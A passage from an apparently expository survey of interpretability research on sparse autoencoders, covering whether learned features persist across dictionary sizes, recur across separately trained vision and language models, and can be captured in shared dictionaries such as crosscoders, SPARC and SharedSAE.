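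pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Suppose C were 5 and each text contained on average 0.01 features from outside the 1,000 most common. A dictionary with 1,000 latents would then have to contain every feature present in at least 5% of texts. Enlarging the dictionary reduces T(m), so the guaranteed list grows from the most common features downwards, and features already on it stay there.

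Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with the example of a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree". But a tree on its own would then have to be a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words and so saves nothing over having "tree" and "sidewalk". The invented word is useful only if the two things almost always occur together. The principle therefore requires that whenever one feature is present, any other given feature has some minimum chance of being absent.

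A hierarchy breaks this requirement, because a text about dogs is always about pets. Their third theorem covers families with one parent feature and two child features, such as "pet" with "dog" and "cat". It predicts that a large enough dictionary will have a latent for each of the three. If a family gets only one latent, it will be roughly "pet". If it gets two, they will be "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no latent will be active for all pets. With a third, "pet" can return alongside "dog" and "cat". Peng's group call mixed latents such as "pet dog" molecules. On this account, splitting is a stage that dictionaries pass through as they grow.

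### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

The group tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The vectors had 3,072 numbers for gemini-embedding-2 and 4,096 for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The group embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes on the vectors, each twice as large as the one before.

They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% were persistent for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron. Matching latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, lowered the figures to 60% and 66%. The proportion was also lower at some other sizes. For Nemotron it was 51% with 512 latents and 39% with 32,768, even though latents in the 32,768 dictionary needed matches in only two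 larger ones.

A shared starting point can inflate such figures. The group set the seed separately for each run and repeated three of the Gemini runs with new seeds.

| Latents | Matched in a rerun of the same size | Persistent, original run | Persistent, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 57% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 49% |

The original runs and the reruns had almost the same persistence, so shared seeds are unlikely to explain it. In the bottom row, only 54% of the latents survived a change of seed, while 48% survived in both larger dictionaries. At that size, changing the number of latents eliminated only slightly more of them than retraining with a different seed did. This is good evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace broad latents with narrow ones.

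If the recovery principle is correct, common features should persist most often, and they did. When persistent and non-persistent latents were compared in pairs, the persistent one was more common 80% to 92% of the time in dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

For the second prediction, the group trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, one of which contained the other four. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on a different collection. The group compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and usually about 1%. Principal component analysis is easy to beat on this measure, because two components with nearly equal variation can rotate a long way after a small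 change in the data. A fairer test of the sparse dictionaries is to compare collections with no texts in common, such as those with and without material from Wikipedia, and the lowest overlap for any pair of collections was still 26%.

The third prediction concerned hierarchies with known categories: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, the researchers found the single latent that detected it best and measured that latent's F1 score on new examples. The average score was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of the three hierarchies. Some parent latents also disappeared and came back. The table shows the Gemini latent that best detected words beginning with "a".

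| Latents | k | Active on "ab" words | Active on "ap" words | Active on "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had its own latent, and the broad latent rarely activated on those words. At the largest size, the narrow latents remained, but the broad latent activated on those words again.

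The rise in k from 32 to 128, rather than the larger dictionary, may have brought it back. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries a k of 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from forcing the codes to be too sparse. Their finding supports a claim about sparsity more than the claim that lost parent features return as dictionaries grow.

The "a" latent also shows that matching latents by direction can overstate how well they persist across dictionary sizes. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, its direction was still almost entirely the "a" direction of the largest dictionary, so the two latents would count as a match. Yet one was active on a quarter of "ab" words and the other on nearly all of them. The lower figures based on activity are therefore safer for a vocabulary whose labels describe when a latent is active.

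### Hierarchies read off the latents

Peng's group also looked for hierarchies without supplying any categories. In the largest Gemini dictionary, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was usually active when the child was, but the child was active on at most half of the parent's texts. They required the overlap to be at least five times what chance would give, and removed links that skipped a generation, which left 114,762 pairs. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

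A latent can have several parents in this scheme, so the result is a network of categories rather than a tree like Wilkins's. The categories also reflect the texts. The food category includes latents for cheese and sausages, as well as latents for questions about the calories in fast food and for the standard notice about percent daily values on nutrition labels. The researchers chose the published branches because they were readable, so those branches don't show how many of the other links would make sense to a person.

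### What the theory takes for granted

Embedding models may be an unusually favourable case. Each vector summarizes a whole text, and the models learn to give related texts similar vectors. Most of the dictionaries in earlier studies came from the middle of a model that predicts the next token, where the activation for "short" has to carry its spelling as well as its meaning. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such activations next. Their results so far don't show that language models in general have atomic features.

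No one can check the postulate directly either, because the true M and K are unknown and real dictionaries don't reconstruct activations exactly. The richness condition is even harder to accept. It applies to every set of K features, so there would have to be texts that combined hash browns, John Coltrane and trigonometric half-angle identities in all sorts of proportions. It also fails wherever features form a hierarchy, because any text about hash browns is also about food.

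No finite collection of texts meets the condition if K is at least 2, because each text supplies one point and a finite number of points fits on a finite number of lines. A dictionary with one entry per text would describe every text in a finite collection with k = 1, but its entries would be useless as basic features. The theorem excludes such a dictionary only by assuming that texts vary without limit. This idealization is reasonable, but the uniqueness of the atoms depends on it.

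The recovery principle has a different weakness, the size of C. With K = 32, the smallest value in the experiments, the constants in the proof make C larger than 10³⁰⁰⁰. The principle would then guarantee nothing if the dictionary omitted a feature that occurred once in a billion texts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and in their simulations autoencoders recovered far more features than it requires. The theorem predicts that some common features will persist but not how many, so it gives no figure to compare with the observed 70%.

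Two of the assumptions also rule out the problems that the critics raised. The independence condition doesn't allow three atomic directions in one plane when K is 2 or more, because some combination of them would cancel out. If a network arranges the weekdays in a flat circle with a direction for each day, the postulate is false for that network. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can produce curved shapes by being active together in regular patterns, and they recovered such shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. Researchers could measure whether the directions for weekdays are nearly independent or lie in one plane.

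The disagreement over absorption depends on how strongly features are present. Let a₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and a₂ the direction for "short", with strengths z₁ and z₂. For any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side is a second way to divide the same activation between two latents. Absorption is the case λ = −1, where the "starts with S" latent has a strength of z₁ − z₂. In Chanin's simulation both strengths were always 1, so this latent was zero whenever "short" was present. Peng and colleagues assume that the child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent. Then z₁ − z₂ would sometimes be negative, but a latent's strength can't be negative, so complete absorption is impossible. Neither assumption is obviously right for real tokens.

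Peng's assumptions still allow positive values of λ, so two dictionaries could have latents that are active on exactly the same texts but have different directions for the child feature. The hierarchical theorem therefore guarantees only that a dictionary will recover which texts activate each feature. If most features belong to hierarchies, it would be better to identify the entries in a shared vocabulary by the texts that activate them than by their directions.

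### Why partial overlap fits both views

Leask's and Peng's results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the numbers measure different things. Bussmann and Leask estimated that about 35% of the latents in a larger dictionary were new compared with a smaller one. Peng's group measured how many latents in a smaller dictionary persisted in larger ones. The 2,974 persistent latents in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 would make up only 2% of the largest dictionary, so most of a smaller dictionary can persist while most of a larger one is new. The recovery principle predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete.

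Someone who believes in atomic features can say that the matched latents are atoms and the rest are either molecules or features too rare for the dictionary to learn reliably. Someone who doesn't can say that a few thousand patterns are so common and distinct that any sparse method will find them, and that beyond these, the activations can be divided up in many equally good ways. Both expect substantial but incomplete overlap, and both expect the common latents to be the most stable.

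Two studies differ about which latents are compounds. Leask and colleagues took an "Einstein" latent from a large dictionary and wrote it as a sum of directions like those in a small dictionary. Peng and colleagues instead started with a latent from a dictionary of 4,096 latents that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They wrote it as a sum of directions from a dictionary of 131,072 latents, where these subjects had separate latents. They used the latents of this largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so their decomposition couldn't have shown whether those latents were compounds too.

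A difference in sparsity might explain the conflict. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 as the size rose from 768 to 98,304. Peng's group increased k from 32 to 128 over a similar range. According to their theory, a large dictionary that is too sparse will keep forming molecules such as "Einstein" because activating "scientist" and "Germany" separately would use too many latents.

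Training large dictionaries on GPT-2 with more latents active at once could test this. If the atomic theory is right, the latents for "scientist" and "Germany" should become active on Einstein's name, and his own latent should come to represent only what is specific to him. But having more latents active might cause other problems. In the Gemma dictionaries with more active latents that Chanin and colleagues tested, the latents for a given first letter missed fewer words starting with that letter but were also active on more words without it.

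## How far separately trained models learn the same features

Two dictionaries for one network describe the same activation space, so researchers can match their latents by direction. They can't do this for two separately trained networks, because the fifth number in one network's activations has no connection with the fifth number in the other's, and the two lists may differ in length. To find out whether both networks have a feature for tennis, researchers need a comparison that doesn't depend on the axes of either network's activation space.

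### Early work on image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and tried to match their neurons one to one, one to several, and group to group. They matched groups because two networks might span the same small subspace with different neurons. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), Li and colleagues found that image networks reliably learned simple edge detectors but sometimes differed in more meaningful features.

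According to *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), Olah and colleagues introduced the universality hypothesis to interpretability research in 2020 and showed that vision models have similar early layers. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta neurons". *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes these as units for similar visual concepts that different vision models share, regardless of their design, task or training data. Rosetta neurons show that some features recur across models, but a shared vocabulary depends on how many features recur.

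### Correlated activity and similar geometry

One solution is to run the same texts through both networks and check whether a latent in one is active when a latent in the other is. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the strengths of the two latents rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a latent in one network has strengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four texts. A latent in the other network with strengths of 6, 2, 0 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with it. One with strengths of 1, 3, 0 and 0 is active on the same texts, but its correlation is only 0.33.

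The other solution is to measure relations inside each network and compare those. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of items (texts or latents) in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) similarly compares tables of similarities between texts. Rotating a network's activations changes neither score, so the two networks' axes don't have to line up. However, both methods give one score for a whole set of items and don't identify which latent in one network corresponds to which in the other.

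### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues used correlated activity to compare two small language models with different designs. Pythia is a transformer, the standard design, in which each token can draw directly on earlier ones, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. Then they ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer.

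The researchers repeated the comparison with a Pythia model trained from another random seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia, to separate the effect of model design from other causes of disagreement.

| Pythia latents compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

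The best of about 590,000 candidates will have some correlation by chance, but random autoencoders averaged less than 0.2. Most of the gap between Mamba's 0.681 and a perfect 1 appeared even when only the autoencoders differed. Retraining Pythia lowered the average by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.044 more. Disagreement between autoencoder seeds therefore limits how much similarity any such comparison can find. The method can also match several Pythia latents to the same Mamba latent, so a high average doesn't mean that the two sets of latents correspond one to one.

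More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. These were mostly simple, responding to a single word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Two latents for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. Two that responded to titles and other names of intellectual works had a correlation of only 0.36, perhaps because each responded most strongly to different examples. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

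These results partly conflict with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents for spelling were less likely to recur between runs on GPT-2. However, they matched latents by direction, which could miss two latents that are active together on the same word fragment but point in different directions.

Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that only one of the designs had, because complex features have low correlations even when their subjects agree. A feature without a close match may be missing from the other model, or it may be present with a different pattern of activation strengths. A shared vocabulary based on high correlations would therefore contain too many entries for single words and too few for abstract subjects.

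### The layout of matched latents

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the two methods. They paired latents by correlated activity and then tested whether the paired latents had the same layout in both models. If the layouts matched and the latents for "king" and "queen" were close together in one model, for example, their partners would also be close together in the other.

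Researchers compared language models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, using RSA and SVCCA. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then looks for combinations of them that correlate across the two sets. For the middle layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero. The latents therefore had a similar overall layout, but the distances between individual latents matched much less closely.

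These scores apply to a small and favourable selection of latent pairs. The researchers removed latents for punctuation and spaces, kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five most activating tokens, and dropped cases where several latents had the same partner. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs, but for two Llama models they kept 7% and got an SVCCA of 0.3. They also calculated the Gemma correlations from only 22,500 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would have activated about twice.

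Groups of latents on one subject often had similar layouts too. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs related to emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings. Pairs related to countries scored 0.72 in Pythia. They scored 0.39 in Gemma, but the difference from random pairings, which scored 0.17, was not statistically significant. The baseline matters for such small groups because a few directions are easier to fit to one another by chance.

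Features in two models can have correlated activity without having similar geometry. Lan and colleagues note that a set of feature pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 could score only 0.03 on SVCCA, which measures geometric similarity. For example, two models might have emotion features that activate on the same texts but are arranged quite differently.

### Models that have never read the same language

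The models in these studies often learned from the same or similar text. Pythia and Mamba, for instance, both learned from a text collection called the Pile. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison, using models each trained on one language. These models shared no training text, vocabulary or parameters, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English models' main training collections.

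In one study, researchers gave models of nine languages translations of the same sentences. The average similarity between two models' representations of whole sentences, measured by CKA, was 0.78, and fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that they no longer matched. For individual words matched across the translations, the average was 0.38, and fell to 0.03 after shuffling. The models' representations were therefore more similar for whole sentences than for individual words. Similarity was also well above the shuffled baseline among five larger models from different research groups.

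After a single rotation to align one model's sentence representations with another's, the nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a second model could use the rotated activations. They took the English model's activation for one country, say France, rotated it, and substituted it for the German model's activation for another country in a sentence about that other country's capital. This made the first country's capital, Paris, a more likely answer in 85% of cases. Among four other languages, the lowest figure was 66%. Random activations had the same effect about half the time, and the receiving model's own activations did 76% to 98% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this as changing the model's prediction, but their measure counts any rise in the probability of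 Paris, even if another answer remains more likely.

This is good evidence that models can develop compatible representations without reading the same text. But the rotation moves whole activations without dividing them into features, so the researchers haven't shown that the English and German models would have matching dictionaries.

### Scoring 8,100 dimensions in 162 vision models

The most direct evidence on whether shared features are also nameable comes from vision. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, showed 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer and turned them into a table S of how similar the model made every pair of photographs. They then approximated the table as

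S ≈ WWᵀ

where W gives each photograph a strength of zero or more on each of 50 dimensions. Two photographs count as similar if they are strong on the same dimensions. If one has a strength of 0.9 on a dimension for animals and the other 0.8, that dimension adds 0.72 to their similarity. The dimensions play the same role as latents, but there are far fewer of them.

Since every model saw the same photographs, each dimension is a list of 22,248 strengths that the researchers could compare directly across models. For each pair of models, they found the best one-to-one pairing of dimensions. The universality of a dimension w is

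u(w) = (1/161) Σ cos²(w, w′)

where w′ is its partner in each of the other 161 models. They corrected this for chance by shuffling the photographs, so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement with every model.

The 8,100 dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64% of the agreement the method could be expected to find. The usual threshold for matched latents is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which squares to 0.49, so even the best dimensions were on average only about as close to their partners as that threshold requires. The ranking of dimensions stayed much the same when the researchers left out whole families of models.

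Human raters judged 1,059 representative dimensions by looking at the 64 photographs with the highest strengths on each and saying whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. The raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, they chose an object or concept, either alone or together with appearance. They chose appearance alone about equally often at every level of universality.

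Most model-specific dimensions had no pattern that people could recognize, and those that did usually grouped photographs by properties such as colour or texture. In a second test, which didn't depend on raters, about 78% of the variation in strength in the most universal tenth of dimensions was between kinds of object, while in the least universal tenth about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

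Mahner and colleagues found that more universal dimensions were easier to interpret at all the depths they tested. This seems to contradict the finding that image networks share edge detectors more reliably than meaningful features, but edge detectors belong to early layers, and the universal dimensions became more conceptual in later ones. The Pythia and Mamba comparison also linked universality to interpretability, since the latents with the poorest matches were mostly meaningless.

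This is the most encouraging result so far for a shared vocabulary, because it suggests that the features most likely to recur are also the easiest to name. However, the choice of photographs probably contributed, since showing a network twelve pictures each of nearly two thousand familiar objects will tend to reveal dimensions for kinds of object. The method also can't recover features in superposition, so some of the dimensions that people couldn't interpret may be mixtures of features they could interpret separately.

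Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one. A vocabulary of only universal dimensions would therefore be readable but would leave out much of what distinguishes one photograph from another inside a model.

The researchers could not explain universality by a model's size, accuracy or design. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (correlation 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (0.76). The researchers suggest that models and brains converge because the same visual world shapes both. They acknowledge that people mostly build models for tasks they find useful, which could make the models agree with one another and with us.

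### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models trained on pictures or texts will converge on the same statistical model of the world as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, as pictures and texts are treated here as shadows of one world. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible causes of the convergence. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

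Huh's group tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model. They then found the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, and counted how many of the ten similar pictures had their captions in that list. The overlap was larger for better language models.

Koepke and colleagues argue that this test detects only rough agreement. With 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and may not be very similar to it because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks out a caption about the same make of car. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the average overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 items, or between one and two shared neighbours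 out of ten. With 15 million items it fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections.

When the researchers instead counted the nearest 1% of each collection, the overlap stayed stable at every size, so pictures and captions do share broad categories. Better language models tended to agree more, but this trend levelled off for recent models when the researchers measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

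On a standard set of photographs, more detailed captions increased the agreement between vision and language models only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it stayed below the agreement between two vision models. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), the agreement between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all of them. Each kind of model arranged the finer directions consistently in its own way, so those directions weren't just noise.

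Studies disagree about what converges. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance and found that overall similarity no longer grew with model size, but the overlap between near neighbours still did. Koepke and colleagues reply that these "near" neighbours were again about the nearest 1%. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes parts of both results, arguing that the correction could have removed the growth in overall similarity, and that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models increasingly match in which items are connected, both locally and overall, but much less in how far apart those items are.

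### Why similar geometry doesn't give a common list

Even if two models' geometry matched perfectly, they might not share a list of features, because the distances between texts don't determine which directions in the space should count as features. For example, two autoencoders trained on the same network start with the same geometry but can still learn quite different latents.

High similarity scores can also depend on very few directions. In an invented example, each of two models has 100 independent directions of variation. The models share three directions, each with a variance of 10, and their other 97 are unrelated and have a variance of 0.5 each. CKA gives each direction a weight equal to its variance squared, so the score is

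(3 × 10²) / (3 × 10² + 97 × 0.5²) = 300 / 324.25 ≈ 0.93

The score is close to perfect, although the models share only 3% of their directions. If the three shared directions separated animals, vehicles and food, the models would have the broadest categories of a vocabulary in common but almost none of the finer ones. Real models may be less extreme, but the vision and language models that Koepke's group tested resembled this case, since three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

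### Agreement from shared training data

Models might also agree because they learned from the same material. If most text about Wimbledon also mentions tennis, representing the two as related helps a model predict text. *Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics behind the Platonic hypothesis leads to a statistic of which things occur together in the data, not to a reality behind the data. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that one would expect broad agreement between pictures and captions from overlapping internet data.

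Shared architecture is another possible cause of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Shared architecture can't explain all of the similarity, because shuffling the translations in the monolingual study removed most of it while leaving the architectures unchanged. It also can't explain the vision results, where untrained networks had almost no universal dimensions.

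The vision study gives some evidence that the range of the training data matters. A model trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for otherwise identical models trained on varied objects. By contrast, seven models trained on different large web datasets had unusually similar scores. This could mean that the choice of data hardly matters, as Mahner and colleagues conclude, or that such datasets have much the same contents.

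If shared data is the main cause, a common vocabulary could still work for models trained on similar web data, as weak universality in Ronge and colleagues' sense would predict. It might fail for a model trained on something else, such as medical scans. Models trained on different languages offer a better test, although their training texts may still describe the same events or include translations of one another. In *Linguistic Universals*, a 2025 proposal, Zhou and Salhan planned to match the latents of such models and to call a feature universal if it appeared in at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. They expected to find features for punctuation and numerals in every model. However, the proposal contains no results, and the 2026 study compared whole activation spaces instead of latents.

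## Training one dictionary for several models

When researchers match latents after training, they compare dictionaries that would differ somewhat even if both came from the same network. They can avoid this by training a single dictionary for all the models, so that each latent has the same number in every model and needs only one label. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent in the shared dictionary is a set of directions, one in each model, that training has tied to the same number. Researchers then have to test whether those directions have the same meaning.

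### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024, and most researchers have used it to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken applied it to models from different families in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). A crosscoder takes two models' activations on the same text, and a separate encoder for each model gives every latent a score. It averages the two scores, keeps the largest averages as a single code, and uses that code to reconstruct both models' activations. Since the code depends on both sets of scores, using a crosscoder as designed requires running both models.

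A latent can matter more to one model than to the other. Researchers measure this by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A latent that contributes equally to both models has R = 0.5, and one that contributes only to model A has R = 1. Training favours values near 0.5, because a latent that reduces both models' errors lowers the total error more than one that reduces only one. A standard crosscoder is therefore likely to exaggerate how much two models share.

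Jiralerspong and Bricken corrected for this by reserving some latents for each model. A reserved latent can't contribute to the other model's reconstruction. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, from the American company Meta, with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. They tested the latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the Party latent up made it produce something like propaganda, and turning the latent down made it give a more truthful answer.

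Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's direction for alignment with the Party. Llama may still have the concept, so two models could need the same word in a vocabulary even though a crosscoder lists their latents as exclusive.

Reserving latents creates the opposite bias, so neither this design nor a standard crosscoder gives a neutral count of the features that two models share. Training will fill the reserved latents whether or not the models differ that much. On artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually also more false ones. In the real models, most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three runs with different seeds.

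### Universal sparse autoencoders and SPARC

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 latents for three vision models. At each training step, they picked a model at random, encoded its activations, and had all three decoders reconstruct their own models' activations from that code. Using the dictionary later requires running only one model. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, though not always on the same parts of the same pictures. On average, when a latent was active for one model, it was active for all three only 27% to 34% of the time. A few latents were active almost only for DinoV2, including some that represent lines converging in the distance.

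Thasarathan's group also compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained separately for each model. Only 23% to 38% of the shared latents had a match, even with the threshold lowered from the usual 0.7 to 0.5. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. They may be right, but differences between random seeds may explain some of the mismatch.

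Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, imposed agreement more strictly. They trained a shared dictionary for the vision model DINO and the image and text halves of CLIP. SPARC adds up each latent's scores from all three, selects the k latents with the highest totals, and uses them for all three. It also trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations, a technique called cross-reconstruction. With both techniques, 84% of the latents were active in all three models. None were active in only one or two, which is nearly guaranteed because no latent can be selected for one model alone. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured whether a latent stood for the same concepts in each model, using Jaccard similarity, the intersection over union from Network Dissection applied to any two sets. SPARC scored 0.80 on a collection of labelled photographs, while a universal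 sparse autoencoder scored 0.22.

SPARC's joint selection requires running every model. When Ognev and colleagues trained SPARC on four language models, it explained 73% of the variance on average with joint selection and 61% when each model selected latents by itself. For Gemma 3, the figure fell from 63% to 25%.

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev's group designed SharedSAE to keep the joint selection during training but let people use one model at a time afterwards. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with 32,768 latents, of which 128 could be active at once.

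The models divide text into tokens differently, so the text has to be aligned before their activations can be compared. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". A program goes through all four token sequences together. Where they differ, it extends whichever model's stretch is shortest until all four cover the same characters, then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. This procedure gave four million aligned positions. About 93% of the stretches were a single token in every model.

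Each model's encoder then turns its activation into a code a_m, with a strength of zero or more for every latent. SharedSAE divides each code by its length and adds up the results, which Ognev and colleagues call votes:

selected latents = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖)

An invented case with two models, three latents and k = 2 shows why the division matters.

| Latent | Code, model A | Code, model B | Raw total | Vote, A | Vote, B | Total vote |
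|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 800 | 803 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The raw totals would select latents 1 and 3, model B's two strongest, and leave out model A's strongest. The votes select latents 1 and 2. This problem occurs in practice because typical activations in the four language models differ in size by a factor of about a thousand. Without the division, Gemma had 93% of the influence on which latents were selected.

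Every model then uses the selected latents, but with the strengths from its own code. Its decoder reconstructs its own activation from these. SharedSAE also takes each model's code, rescales it to the size of another model's, and passes it through the other model's decoder. Training minimizes

(average error on own activations) + (average error on other models' activations)

plus a small term that discourages latents from becoming permanently inactive. SharedSAE divides each squared error by the squared length of the activation. The cross-reconstruction term pushes latent 500 towards the same meaning in every model, because the strength of latent 500 in Qwen has to be useful for reconstructing Llama.

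In half the training steps, one model chosen at random selects the latents for all four. This prepares each encoder to work without the others. In an early experiment, Gemma's reconstruction score when it selected latents by itself was 0.155 without this training and 0.727 with it.

SharedSAE has 478 million training parameters, as many as four separate autoencoders with the same number of latents each. But it needs only 32,768 labels instead of the 131,072 that four separate dictionaries would need.

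### Results on four small models

A shared dictionary could fail by describing each model badly, so the table compares the methods with dedicated autoencoders, each trained on a single model. SharedSAE and SPARC selected latents from one model at a time. The last column shows how well the models predicted text when the reconstructions replaced their real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions were no worse than with the real activations, and 0 means they were no better than with the average activation.

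| Method | Explained variance | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated autoencoders | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explained 0.803 of the variance, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 explained by the dedicated autoencoders. Much of the older methods' shortfall came from Gemma. On the other three models, SPARC averaged 0.73 and the crosscoder 0.69.

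Ognev and colleagues then checked whether each latent in the shared dictionary was strong on the same text in different models. When each model selected latents by itself, the median correlation was 0.785. When they paired each latent in the dedicated dictionaries with its best match in another model, the median was 0.428. Two dictionaries trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median best match of 0.77, so the shared dictionary's latents corresponded between different models about as well as separately trained latents did within one model.

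The models overlapped less on individual tokens. On average, only 59 of the 128 latents selected by each model were shared by all four. These 59 were mostly the important ones, since they explained 0.725 of the variance by themselves. A description of a token in the common vocabulary would therefore include its main features in every model, but more than half of the entries would depend on the model.

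Very few latents seemed to belong to only one model. Ognev's group closely examined 66 candidates and found 24 that did, 21 of them Gemma's. This count is weak evidence of how many unique features the models have, because SharedSAE, like the standard crosscoder, gains more from a latent that helps every model. It may therefore leave unique features in the part of the activations it doesn't reconstruct.

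### Scoring one label on four models

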